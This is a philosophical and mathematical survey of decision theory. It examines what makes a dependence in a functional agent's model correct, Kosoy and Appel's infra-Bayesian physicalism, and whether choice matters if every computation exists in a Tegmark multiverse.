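Demski suggests that hypotheticals about a function's output are subjective, as probabilities may be. Many Bayesians think that no fact determines what probabilities an agent should start with, but that decision theory can advise her once she has some. A correspondent quoted by MIRI goes further and says that people go wrong in how they write down problems involving good predictors, not in their decision theories, and that standard methods give the right answer once the problem is written down correctly.

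This reply makes the advice definite, but the advice may be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate only agents whose models are accurate, because watching someone play chess while she thinks the game is checkers reveals little about her skill. They also restrict their claim of superiority for the theory to agents with accurate beliefs. So they still need to explain what makes a dependence in a model accurate.

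### Two models of one predictor

Suppose Mara and Nell are both Scottish and run the same decision-making code. They know the same things about the predictor in Newcomb's problem, namely that she was right about 99% of past players, and that 99% of Scots took one box while 99% of English players took both. Mara has always thought that such a record comes from running a copy of each player's decision function, and Nell that it comes from looking up each player's nationality. Both explanations lead one to expect 99% accuracy, so the record doesn't change either woman's mind.

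In Mara's model, an arrow runs from her function's output to the prediction. She values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so she takes one. In Nell's model, the arrow to the prediction comes from her nationality. The predictor will have filled the box for any Scot, so Nell values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000, and she takes both.

| What the predictor really does | Mara's average payoff | Nell's average payoff |
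|---|---|---|
| **Runs a copy of each player's function** | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **Looks up each player's nationality** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

One of the women has a false belief about how the predictor works, though neither has reasoned badly from her model. They could find out whose belief is false by looking at the few English players who took one box. A predictor who runs copies would have been right about nearly all of these players, while one who goes by nationality would have been wrong about all of them.

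Nell may also be too confident. If she gives probability c to the copying explanation, taking one box gains her $979,000 × c and costs her $1,000 × (1 − c). She should take both boxes only if c is below about 0.001, so she has to be about 99.9% sure that the predictor uses nationality. This is an ordinary disagreement about a predictor's methods, and it gives no reason to think dependence is subjective.

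### Armstrong's pragmatic version

The nationality predictor comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Stuart Armstrong, a decision theorist, used the example in 2026 when he proposed a "pragmatic" functional decision theory in response to the later critique by Bentham's Bulldog. Armstrong asks whether an agent can find a translation between her decision process and something else, check it, and benefit from it, rather than trying to define when two algorithms are the same.

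Let f be the agent's function from situations to choices, and g the function of some other process. A translation φ pairs the inputs of f with those of g, and the outputs of f with those of g, so that one can translate in either direction. The functions are isomorphic if

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

In words, translating an input of g into the agent's terms, applying f and translating the result back always gives what g gives. The translation may cover only some inputs. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer. The agent then proceeds in four steps:

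1. She works out what a causal decision theorist would do and the expected value of doing it.
2. She looks for likely isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each φ, she finds the best f on the assumption that adopting f also sets the other process to φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. She weights this by the probability that φ is correct, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as the causal theorist supposes.
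4. If the best result beats the causal one, she adopts that f. If not, she does what the causal theorist would do.

The second step uses familiar methods. Identical code on two machines is an easy case. If she can't look inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one on which it differs from her. She can test a predictor in randomized trials to check that it isn't relying on a superficial correlation.

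Armstrong draws on the study of *program equilibrium*, a branch of game theory in which players submit programs that can read one another's code. Early results allowed cooperation only between identical programs, and later ones extended it to programs that differ. He also treats some predictors as players. Nicolas Macé had likewise described a perfect predictor as a second player who sees the agent's move and makes the best response to it. Armstrong's example is a hacker who encrypts a company's data only if she expects the company to pay. A company that never pays will suffer on the rare occasion when she wrongly expects it to, but its policy prevents most attacks.

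This version avoids several objections. A reversed minus sign is another translation. The US economy is irrelevant until somebody finds a translation that an agent could use, and Armstrong knows of none. The agent needs no theory of impossible worlds, because she considers only which input-output rule to adopt. MacAskill's series of increasingly sophisticated predictors is also less troubling, because the advice switches when the probability of a suitable isomorphism passes a threshold, and the two options are equally good at that threshold.

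But the fourth step needs a correction. Suppose the agent expects to take one box and is therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full. By causal reasoning, the causal theorist's act is then worth $990,000 + $1,000 = $991,000, which is more than the $990,000 from one-boxing, so she would take both boxes. To avoid this, she has to assume that φ is correct when she evaluates the causal theorist's act as well, which lowers its value to $11,000.

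More seriously, an isomorphism doesn't guarantee dependence. A random table that happens to match the agent's function passes every test with new inputs. The third step assumes that adopting f *sets* the other process, but a match between f and g doesn't imply this. Armstrong sees this problem in the case of a gene that correlates with two-boxing. He rejects the gene because nobody could observe it changing with the agent's decision, so his version still depends on a covariation test.

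### Models that fit the same observations

Mara and Nell can settle their disagreement by looking at the right players, but other disagreements about dependence are harder. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same table of probabilities fits both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The player's predisposition corresponds to the lesion, the prediction to the cancer, and an empty box to death. A causal agent can use the same graph for both problems, but a functional agent can't, because she needs an arrow from her function to the prediction and none from her function to the cancer. She can't work out from frequencies alone where to draw the arrow, though she could still examine how predictors and lesions work.

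Observation can't settle whether a rock is an instance of an agent's function. Suppose the function returns "cooperate" and the rock ends up in condition r. One model has an arrow from the function to the rock and another doesn't, but both give the same predictions about sunlight, air and every condition the rock passes through. They differ only about what would happen if the function returned "defect", which it never does. Demski's analogy fails here. Evidence tends to bring two Bayesians together when their starting probabilities lead them to expect different observations, but these two models always lead to the same expectations. If there is no other way to choose between them, the model-relative reply has only moved the indeterminacy from the physical world into the agent's model.

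Simplicity might determine which arrows belong in the agent's model of the world. Sunlight and air already explain the rock's state, so an arrow to the rock adds nothing. But the twin's neurons already explain the twin's behavior, so a causal decision theorist could delete the arrow to the twin for the same reason.

A reader of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* proposes a better test in a comment. Two calculators run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The test is useless for sums that you can do at once, but an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know her own output. The commenter imagines an agent written in the programming language C who sits in a red room, and whose twin sits in a blue room. The twin's code is in "c", which is C with capital and small letters exchanged. The agent reasons as follows:

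1. Suppose that my program cooperates in my situation.
2. Exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout the computation leaves every step valid, so the program would also cooperate in a blue room with a twin in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does.
4. So my twin cooperates.

With the arrow to the twin, the agent therefore doesn't have to simulate the twin's circuits. An arrow to the rock would save her no work, because whoever wrote the mapping already had to know the rock's state.

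Bentham's Bulldog expects a problem for any test of this kind. If a gene correlates with two-boxing, an agent who learns that her algorithm takes one box also learns something about her genes, so she seems to be following evidential decision theory again. Counting only effects on other algorithms doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm checks whether people have a certain lesion, and if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. If an agent doesn't smoke, that is evidence that the algorithm didn't damage her health.

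The agent in the red room, however, relies only on what the programs are, while the inference about the lesion relies on statistics about who smokes. If the agent starts from a description of the lesion-checking algorithm and supposes that her own function has a different output, the algorithm still finds whatever lesion is there.

### Whether algorithms are basic

The model-relative reply assumes that the agent's model has a variable for her function. Some decision theorists defend this with an *algorithmic ontology*, the view that an agent is an algorithm that may run in many places, rather than a particular physical thing. Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that algorithms are basic, and thinks it more plausible that they are abstractions people use to represent physical processes that turn inputs into outputs. Wanting to cooperate with an exact copy doesn't support the algorithmic view, because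 an agent who follows evidential decision theory and takes herself to be a single physical object also cooperates.

Wei Dai replied that the algorithmic view had seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. A program that knows its source code S can define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X", but no agent could know itself in complete physical detail. Dai admitted that this leaves out humans, who don't know their source code. DiGiovanni answered that "decision" may be a vague concept. A person can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X, given everything else she knows.

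If DiGiovanni is right, an agent needs only her expectations, not a fact about implementation. But she then has to rely on self-knowledge to screen off misleading correlations, such as the one in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even perfect self-knowledge doesn't help in the termite letter case.

An agent might also use a variable for her function without believing that algorithms are basic. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) disputes this with the case of an AI whose creator immediately blackmails it, before it can commit to anything. The post argues that refusing to pay makes sense only on some unusual metaphysical assumption, such as that the AI may exist only inside the blackmailer's reasoning. Commenters reply that one can use a model to decide without taking it as literally true, just as one can use probabilities without believing in branching universes.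 The author, who is sympathetic to such assumptions, answers that a model's convenience is no reason to leave them unstated. The commenters seem right that the calculation needs no parallel realities. But the AI has already received the blackmail letter, and the calculation alone doesn't show why it should prefer the policy with the best average outcome to the act that would now lose it the least.

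### Whether performance can decide

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that functional agents end up with more than other agents. They set aside unfair problems, in which someone rewards or punishes agents for their decision theory rather than their choices, but they can't yet define fairness precisely. If someone punishes everyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a functional agent, that agent always loses, while others may win.

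Schwarz denies that faring well is the measure of rationality. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes when both are transparent, even though people who irrationally take one usually leave much richer. Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton argue more generally that principles about performing well give little guidance on what to do. Everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't choose something certain to be worse, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that "worse" means something different under each way of building hypotheticals. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Christiano, who attributes much of the dispute to different ideas of what decision theory is for.

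Another critic imagines a "genetic decision theory", on which an agent is a set of genes. Identical twins then count as one agent, so they cooperate and earn more than causal agents, but the critic argues that nobody should conclude from this that people are their genes. The example is less damaging than it looks, because the theory relies on a prediction that identical twins will choose alike, and anyone can check that they often don't. A genetic theorist whose twin follows causal decision theory cooperates and gets nothing.

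Suppose a researcher compares how well decision theories perform by assigning them to people with coin tosses. In the smoking case, the lesion is about equally common in every group, so the groups that smoke do better. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when she tosses the coins. If she tosses them before the predictor studies the players, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If she tosses them after the predictor has filled the boxes, two-boxers average $1,000 more. Causal and functional theorists can accept all these figures but disagree about which version of the experiment a choice resembles.

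In the case of the rock and the prize, the rock ends up in a winning condition equally often in every group no matter when the researcher tosses the coins, as long as nobody chose the winning conditions by studying the players. Performance can therefore count against a model that ties an agent to a rock, even though it can't settle the choice between causal and functional decision theory.

### What makes a dependence correct

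A dependence in an agent's model can be wrong because the model misdescribes the process. This happens to Nell if the predictor really runs copies, and to an agent who mistakes a random table for a compiled one. A dependence can also be wrong because it doesn't follow from the model's description of the process, even if that description is accurate, as with the arrow to the rock.

A dependence is correct if it follows from a true description of the process and an assumption about the function's output, without using the function's actual output. Proof-searching agents limit what follows by "playing chicken", which means taking any action they prove they won't take. Nobody has a satisfactory equivalent for imperfect predictors.

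Accepting this standard means giving up part of the model-relative reply. An agent whose model links her to a rock is mistaken, even if she never observes anything that conflicts with her model. The standard also covers the accidental duplicate in a distant galaxy, where the coin-tossing experiment can't be used because no researcher could assign a theory to both the duplicate and the agent. A causal theorist can accept every such derivation and still hold the duplicate's act fixed when she compares her options. Learning more about what the duplicate computes wouldn't change her mind, because she disagrees about how to use the model, not about what belongs in it.

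## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a formal test for which computations run

Physics describes the world without singling out any observer. An agent who believes such a description must still work out where her own program runs before she can tell what she will see or what depends on her choice. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy now calls formal computational realism, is a mathematical theory of how she could do this.

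Standard models of artificial agents avoid the problem by describing everything in terms of the agent's inputs and outputs. To use a physical theory, such an agent needs *bridge rules*, which translate particles into, say, the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, object that bridge rules are complicated and give the agent's inputs too much importance. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. This event is simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs, so the agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the pixels go black.

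Kosoy and Appel's agent knows its own source code and looks for that code in the world. Kosoy explained in an interview (Filan 2022, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*) that the universe runs a program if different outputs of the program would make the physical world look different. This criterion is the covariation test with exact definitions.

### Programs, physical states and hypotheses

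The theory starts with a set of programs. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program in the set, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most of them include at least one incorrect output. For example, one assigns 42 to a program that computes 7 × 9.

A second set, Φ, contains the possible histories of the physical world. Each hypothesis may describe these histories in its own terms, such as atoms or tennis balls.

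A hypothesis Θ connects the two sets. It consists of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical history. There are usually many distributions in Θ, because the agent may have no view at all about how probable a program's output is. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for every distribution in the set and judges each policy by its worst expected result. (Strictly, the members of Θ are "contributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and Θ also contains every smaller version of each member.)

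The smallest useful example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a world with one physical bit. We can write each pair as the output followed by the bit:

- In the *copying world*, the bit equals the output, so the possible pairs are 00 and 11.
- In the *fixed world*, the bit is 0 whatever the output, so the possible pairs are 00 and 10.

In both cases the agent has no view about the output, so Θ contains every distribution over the possible pairs.

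### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* takes Θ and adds a third item to each pair, the set α of computational universes that the physical world doesn't rule out. For one program that outputs 0 or 1, α = {0} means that the world contains the fact that the output is 0. If α = {0, 1}, the world contains no information about the output, so it doesn't run the program. With more possible outputs, the world can contain partial information. For example, if a predictor records only that an answer is positive, α contains every universe in which the answer is positive.

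A contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. Every triple to which θ gives any weight has y in α. The true outputs must be among those that the world leaves open.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace each y by s(y), leaving α and x alone. Delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

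The second condition matters most. If the physical world leaves another output open, we should be able to switch to that output without changing anything physical, and the result should still be consistent with the hypothesis.

Suppose that the output is 0, the bit is 0 and α = {0, 1}. Switching the output to 1 gives the pair 10. The copying world doesn't allow this pair, so the triple fails there, but the fixed world does allow it. If α = {0} instead, condition 2 deletes the switched triple, and there is nothing left to object to. The table gives the results for every triple that at least one of the worlds allows:

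| Output | α | Bit | Copying world | Fixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | {1} | 1 | Allowed | Excluded |
| 1 | {1} | 0 | Excluded | Allowed |
| 0 | {0, 1} | 0 | Excluded | Allowed |
| 1 | {0, 1} | 0 | Excluded | Allowed |

The copying world definitely runs the program, because α never contains both outputs. The fixed world may or may not run it.

When the bit is an unreliable copy, the test bounds a probability instead of giving a yes or no. For a program with a one-bit output, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the world doesn't run it is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the physical distributions for the two outputs. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. If a predictor is right 99% of the time whatever the agent does, d is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98,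 so the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 2%. Such a predictor is equivalent to one who copies the agent's output 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which is right half the time.

### Relabeled rocks and secret keys

A rock whose final condition depends only on sunlight and air is like the fixed world. Labeling that condition "cooperate" doesn't change this, because relabeling physical states can't create a difference between two identical distributions. If somebody worked out what the program does in order to write the labels, a world containing the written labels does run the program, but the rock plays no part in running it.

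A bit that always shows the opposite of the output passes the test, just as a copy does, because the possible pairs are 01 and 10. MacAskill's foreign calculator is therefore not a problem for the test.

Whether the world runs a program can depend on how much detail Φ includes. Suppose a predictor uses a program's one-bit output as her forecast and tosses a coin to decide whether to store it as it is or reversed. The result of the toss is her secret key. If Φ contains only the stored bit, that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program outputs, so the world might not run the program. If Φ also contains the key, the two outputs lead to entirely different physical states, so the world definitely runs it. With the original bridge transform, a more detailed description can reveal additional programs but can never remove one that a coarser description has established.

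The transform also applies to a whole world and doesn't return a list of places. To ask about the rock alone, we have to choose a Φ that describes only the rock.

### From running programs to choices

The agent's preferences are a *loss function* L(y, α), which depends only on facts about what programs output and on which of those facts the world contains. An agent who wants diamonds has to choose a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and then want the world to run simulations of that physics with diamonds in them. She can't prefer real diamonds to simulated ones. A selfish agent wants the world to run her own program with pleasant inputs.

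To evaluate a policy π, she keeps only the possibilities C(π) in which her program's outputs agree with π. For a single hypothesis,

loss of π = the highest expected L among members of Br(Θ) that give weight only to C(π).

She chooses the policy with the lowest loss.

In Newcomb's problem, money can matter only through the computations it pays for. Suppose that each dollar pays for a different happy day in somebody's life, and that the agent's loss is the number of these days, out of a possible 1,001,000, that the world doesn't run. Under her hypothesis, her program's output is left open, but the prediction matches it 99% of the time.

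- If she takes one box, her loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.
- If she takes both, it is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.

So she takes one box, for the same reason as a functional agent. According to a comment on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, the infra-Bayesian rule also agrees with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but not in every case.

The full theory departs from updateless decision theory in one respect. Somebody might simulate the agent with false memories. If she were responsible for what she does in such simulations, she could never safely learn from her memory. Kosoy and Appel therefore make her responsible for an output only if the world ran her program at every earlier step she remembers, and she would have acted at those steps as she remembers acting.

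This can cost her money. Suppose she presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if she would take one box after pressing A and also after pressing B. If her policy is to press A, she doesn't treat that policy as determining what she would output after pressing B. In the worst case that output is "two boxes", which leaves the opaque box empty whatever she does after pressing A, so she may take both boxes, whereas an updateless agent would take one.

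Selfish agents raise another difficulty. In Dai's coin-toss case, if the coin lands tails, the predictor may run the agent's program on the input "heads" to see whether she would pay. A selfish physicalist counts that simulated experience as her own, so her losses may not match those in the usual statement of the problem. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents who aren't selfish can avoid this difficulty, but leave this for later work.

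### Recordings and replays

Kosoy and Appel prove that adding something to a description doesn't change which computational facts the world contains, as long as the addition depends on the programs only through what was already there. A film of the agent's act depends on the programs only through the act, so including the film in Φ alongside the act doesn't change those facts.

If Φ contains only the film, however, what the film shows depends on the program's output, so the world counts as running the program. The transform therefore doesn't distinguish implementing a program from recording its result. A compiled lookup table counts for the same reason as the film, but a random table doesn't. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision of the theory, accepts a similarly broad notion of instantiation, on which arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid instantiates the calculation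 of 7 × 9.

This breadth suits an agent who wants to know what depends on her, but it is stranger as an account of whose experiences exist. A film of the agent's act records only her final output, but a complete log of her brain states would record the result of every step, so a world containing only that log would count as running her whole deliberation. In practice, the physical history also includes the original deliberation, and the theory doesn't count copies, so a thousand replays of an electric shock add nothing to the first. Kosoy defends this by asking Filan when two servers side by side become a single machine that computes each byte twice to guard against errors.

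### The monotonicity requirement

In the fixed world, the original transform allows α to be {0} or {0, 1}, so the agent can't rule out that the program is running. In general, the agent can be sure that some programs are running, but can never rule any program out. Kosoy and Appel want this result, because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further programs. Even quantum fields might be a rough description of something finer.

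The agent judges policies by the worst case. If she hated a program, the worst case would be that it runs no matter what she does, so her hatred could never affect her choice. The loss function may as well obey the *monotonicity requirement*, which says that running more programs, with their outputs held fixed, is never worse. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, her loss must be highest when she sees neither and lowest when the world runs her program on both inputs. The requirement also implies that nothing is worse than death for a selfish agent, and that nothing is worse for other agents than the destruction of everything they care about.

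Most people can imagine lives they would rather nobody lived, so this is a serious objection. Kosoy and Appel think the most likely explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, but they also consider the possibilities that the theory is wrong or that we should accept its odd consequences.

The requirement also complicates applications of the theory. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* considers the probability that an agent observes a given history. The highest value the theory allows for this probability is always 1, because an undetected copy of the agent might be observing the history, so the paper has to use the probability that nobody observes it.

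The 2025 revision removes the requirement. Its *conservative* bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which α is as large as the hypothesis allows, so a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis requires it to. In the fixed world, only α = {0, 1} remains and the program definitely isn't running. This change excludes the rock outright and lets an agent prefer that some programs not run. Several proofs in the quantum paper rely on monotonicity, so its results don't automatically carry over.

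### What the hypothesis has to supply

The conservative transform has a drawback, which appears if the agent in the fixed world learns that the program outputs 0. She removes the pair 10 from her hypothesis and keeps 00. A triple with α = {0, 1} now fails condition 2, because switching the output to 1 gives a pair she no longer allows. The program therefore goes from "definitely not running" to "definitely running", although the physical bit hasn't changed. The original transform also ends up counting the program as running, but it left that possibility open from the start.

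In the comments on the original post, Kosoy accepts that the universe always counts as running "2 + 2". She adds that if the agent used a single probability distribution instead of a set of them, nearly every program would count as running. So the theory avoids triviality only where the agent has Knightian uncertainty, including about its own choice.

Kosoy and Appel give a partial reply, which is that an agent who has learned a program's output is herself part of the physical world, so the world now contains that output, and other agents who know what she has learned should agree. This works if Φ includes her reasoning, but it doesn't help with a hypothesis that has the output built in and describes only a rock. They suggest that theorems about when physicalist agents must agree might show how far these facts are objective.

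It is also uncertain whether the transform has the right definition. The paper on quantum mechanics says that letting s be any function "doesn't feel fully principled", because s can then mix the outputs of unrelated programs. The 2025 revision proposes looking for a list of axioms that only one transform satisfies. It also calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining gap.

A more basic question is how the agent arrives at a hypothesis that links her program to her twin and not to a rock. Filan asked whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a wide range of hypotheses, favors simpler ones, and narrows them down with evidence. But as with the arrows in an agent's world-model, observation can't rule out a link to the rock, and a preference for simplicity could remove the link to the twin along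 with the link to the rock.

Kosoy and Appel allow for worlds in which the agent isn't a separate ingredient. In such worlds, her influence comes from a link between her beliefs about her own program and her beliefs about the program that computes the physics. She has to believe that if her program returned "defect", the physics program, applied to her twin's neurons, would compute that the twin defects too. Proof-searching agents try to derive such links, whereas the bridge transform takes them as given.

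## Deciding when every computation is realized somewhere

An agent who applies strict tests may find only a few instances of her decision function. But some people believe that every computation happens somewhere. If they are right, her function would run in every possible kind of surroundings, including some where a kind act does harm and others where a cruel act does good. It isn't obvious that she would then have any reason to choose one act over another.

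### Rocks, dust and mathematical structures

One source of this belief is unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that any ordinary lump of matter carries out every computation. Putnam's theorem is the main argument for it, so refuting Putnam removes most of its support.

Another source is the *dust theory*, from the 1994 novel *Permutation City* by Greg Egan (not the philosopher Egan who writes about mathematical contents). In it, a character runs a computer copy of his own mind and computes the copy's states out of order. In *The Dust Theory*, Egan explains that he wanted to dramatize the idea that the arrangement of a mind's states in time or space makes no difference to its experience. If that is right, the states needn't belong to one machine. Events scattered across the universe, the "dust", would contain a mind as long as some way of collecting them gave the mind's successive states.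 Putnam used the states of a single rock in the order they occurred, but in the dust theory an interpretation mapping may collect states from any place and time.

Someone who rejects Putnam's argument about the rock because the rock's states don't cause one another in the right way will want to reject Egan's dust theory for the same reason. Egan answers that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. A refutation of Putnam therefore counts against the dust theory only if the critic can also defend a stronger notion of causation.

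Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning implementation:

1. There is an external reality that doesn't depend on human beings.
2. A complete description of it would make sense to aliens or computers that lack our concepts, so it can't rely on words like "particle" that we understand through human experience.
3. Without such words, only abstract entities and the relations between them remain, and these make up a mathematical structure.
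4. If two structures match in all their relations, they are the same structure. So reality doesn't just fit a mathematical description but is a mathematical structure.

Tegmark then asks why only this structure should exist physically. He proposes that they all do, and calls the collection the Level IV multiverse. It doesn't contain everything people can imagine, because a story like "God created Adam and Eve" depends on what the words mean to us. Without those meanings, it describes only three elements and a relation between them. Tegmark also suspects that the only structures that exist are those defined by computations that always finish.

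A computer's run repeatedly applies one rule to a number, so it is also a mathematical structure. On Tegmark's view, it exists whether or not any matter implements it, even if Putnam's triviality argument fails.

### Dai's original formulation

*Towards a New Decision Theory* recommends Tegmark's multiverse as the default setting for decision theory. Dai's reason is that an agent can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist, and might care about some of them even if they don't exist physically.

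Dai's agent, the program S, has a list of programs that it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. An execution history is everything that happens when one of them runs. The agent's utility function ranks whole lists of histories, with one history for each program. When S receives an input X, it does the following:

1. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each list of histories would be if S returned Y on input X. Dai leaves this step to an unspecified "mathematical intuition".
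2. It multiplies the probability of each list by the list's utility and adds up the results.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

The 2009 post has the agent choose an output for the input it has received. Dai later changed this to a choice of a whole map from inputs to outputs. Suppose that two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one says "left" and the other says "right". Choosing each output separately gives neither copy a reason to say one word and not the other, but the map "1 to left, 2 to right" wins the prize. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a map f as

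EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

Here E is a list of histories, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if the agent uses the map f. The agent finds the best map once and then looks up its output for the input it receives.

The formula contains no probability of being in one program rather than another. Suppose P₁ and P₂ both call S with the same input, and the agent cares about them equally. Pressing a button gains 3 units in P₁ and loses 2 in P₂. An agent in this position can't find out which program she is in. Dai's agent doesn't need to know, because her output takes effect in both programs and pressing gains 1 unit overall.

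Such an agent can still learn from experience, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red, and scores better for more accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, the input is the history "red". S receives this input only in runs that begin with a red ball, where four of the nine remaining balls are red. The output with the best average score is therefore 4/9, the same probability a Bayesian would give after updating on the first draw. Runs that begin with a white ball add the same amount to every option's score, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probability to zero.

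### The argument that choice is pointless

Readers asked Egan why his characters should care about achieving their goals if versions of them will live through the same set of events anyway. The full argument is:

1. Every possible history happens somewhere.
2. So the same histories happen whatever the agent does, and the total good in them is the same.
3. An agent has reason to prefer one act to another only if it makes the total better.
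4. So she has no reason to prefer any act.

Egan answers only that some people who believed this would become passive and others wouldn't.

Robert Adams raised a similar objection to David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are as real as ours. In a passage that sordavie (2004) quotes, Lewis in effect rejects step 3. He says that a person who wants to live wants something to be true of herself, and that wanting the whole system of worlds to be different is futile because it couldn't be different. Dai's agent can't easily give this reply. Her utility function ranks lists of histories, so she does want the whole system to meet a condition. If she wanted things only for herself, she would have to say which of her many instances she was.

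Tegmark raises a narrower version of the problem when he asks whether a simulated universe exists "more" if somebody runs the simulation. In his view, the universe already exists as a mathematical structure, and its complete description might fit on a memory stick. He thinks it would be absurd if the stick affected whether that universe was real. Someone who ran simulations to create happy beings would then be wasting her time.

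A functional or updateless decision theorist can object to step 2. A program that calls S with input X receives the same output in every possible history. If X describes a drowning child and S returns "rescue", then S returns "rescue" in every universe that runs it on X. In other universes, somebody very like the agent walks past the child, but that person computes a different function. The agent's choice settles what her own function does wherever it runs.

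### A collection fixed by logic

One might object that nothing is left for her to settle, since the code of S already determines its output and mathematical structures can't be other than they are. Nesov considers this worry in *Controlling Constant Programs*, for a single world program that takes no inputs. The program's result already takes the agent's decision into account. She usually can't infer in advance whether a statement about her decision, such as "agent() = 1", is true, but she can make it true by deciding, and further facts about the world follow from it.

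This answer seems good as far as it goes. Any deterministic universe is fixed in the same way by its laws and starting state. If that made choice pointless, choice would be pointless even if only one deterministic universe existed, and the existence of the others would add nothing to the argument.

But the answer relies on logical interventions. When the agent compares two outputs, at least one of the collections she imagines is impossible. She also must not know her own output, because knowing it would allow spurious proofs, as Nesov explains in *notion of preference in ambient control*. Dai says that applying the theory to Tegmark's multiverse would require a fully general method for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which the 2009 post leaves as an open problem. The answer won't convince someone who already rejects logical interventions in Newcomb's problem, but it gives no new reason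 to reject them.

Even with logical interventions, there is a gap in the reply to step 2. For any program P in which S decides whether to rescue a child, Tegmark's collection also contains a longer program P*. It runs exactly like P, except that it reverses the result of this one decision:

| Output of S | What happens in P | What happens in P* |
|---|---|---|
| **"Rescue"** | The child lives | The child drowns |
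| **"Walk past"** | The child drowns | The child lives |

One child lives and one drowns whatever S returns. The output only changes which program produces which outcome. So if the agent cares equally about both programs, the totals are the same either way and step 2 is right after all. She has a reason to rescue the child only if P counts for more than P*. The dust theory has no obvious way to make P count for more, because no program generates the dust.

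### How weights change the answer

Dai's theory lets the agent weight each program, as long as what she wants to happen in one doesn't depend on what happens in another. If she weights programs by description length, P* gets less weight than P because it needs extra code for the exception.

Suppose that an option gains 1 unit in a universe of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, loses 1,000 units in a universe of weight 2⁻¹²⁰, and changes nothing anywhere else. Its total value is

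1 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1,000 × 2⁻¹²⁰ = (1,048,576 − 1,000) × 2⁻¹²⁰.

This is positive, so she should take the option. The first universe has about a million times the weight of the second, which more than makes up for the larger loss. If both universes had the same weight w, the option would be worth −999w and she should refuse it. She should also refuse if the descriptions differed by nine bits instead of 20, because the first universe would then have only 512 times the weight of the second.

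Everyday choices depend on weights in the same way. An agent's input in an ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma also occurs in universes that look the same but have a hidden law that ruins anyone who cooperates. A commenter on Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* imagines worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red paint. We ignore such worlds when we decide what to do, which amounts to giving them very little weight. We can't weight all worlds equally, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.

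### Measure, degree of existence and caring

Tegmark suggests that an objective measure over structures might give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The weights would depend on the choice of encoding, as they do with the universal distribution, and he calls this dependence a major concern. In the example above, an encoding that cut the difference from 20 bits to nine would reverse the decision. There may also be no general method for telling whether two descriptions define the same structure, which matters if each description adds weight.

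Even if we could choose an encoding, we would still need a reason to care about the resulting numbers. Kent's *One world versus many* (2009) makes this point with an imaginary multiverse. Whenever someone presses a red button, several successors replace her universe, one for each possible outcome. Some inhabitants come to believe that the laws of their multiverse give each successor a weight. In one version they are wrong, and there is no fact about the weights, not even that they are equal. In another version the successors do have numbers attached, but in a way that gives the inhabitants no reason to use them in their decisions. Kent also imagines creators who make many copies of each successor in proportion to its weight, so that the weights at least correspond to how many universes have each outcome.

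The numbers would matter more clearly if they measured how much each universe exists. Scott Alexander takes this view in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, writing that simpler universes "exist more". This would help explain why we see an orderly world. Egan rejects the "pure" dust theory because it lacks such an explanation. He argues that if every arrangement containing observers were equally real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful universe by billions to one.

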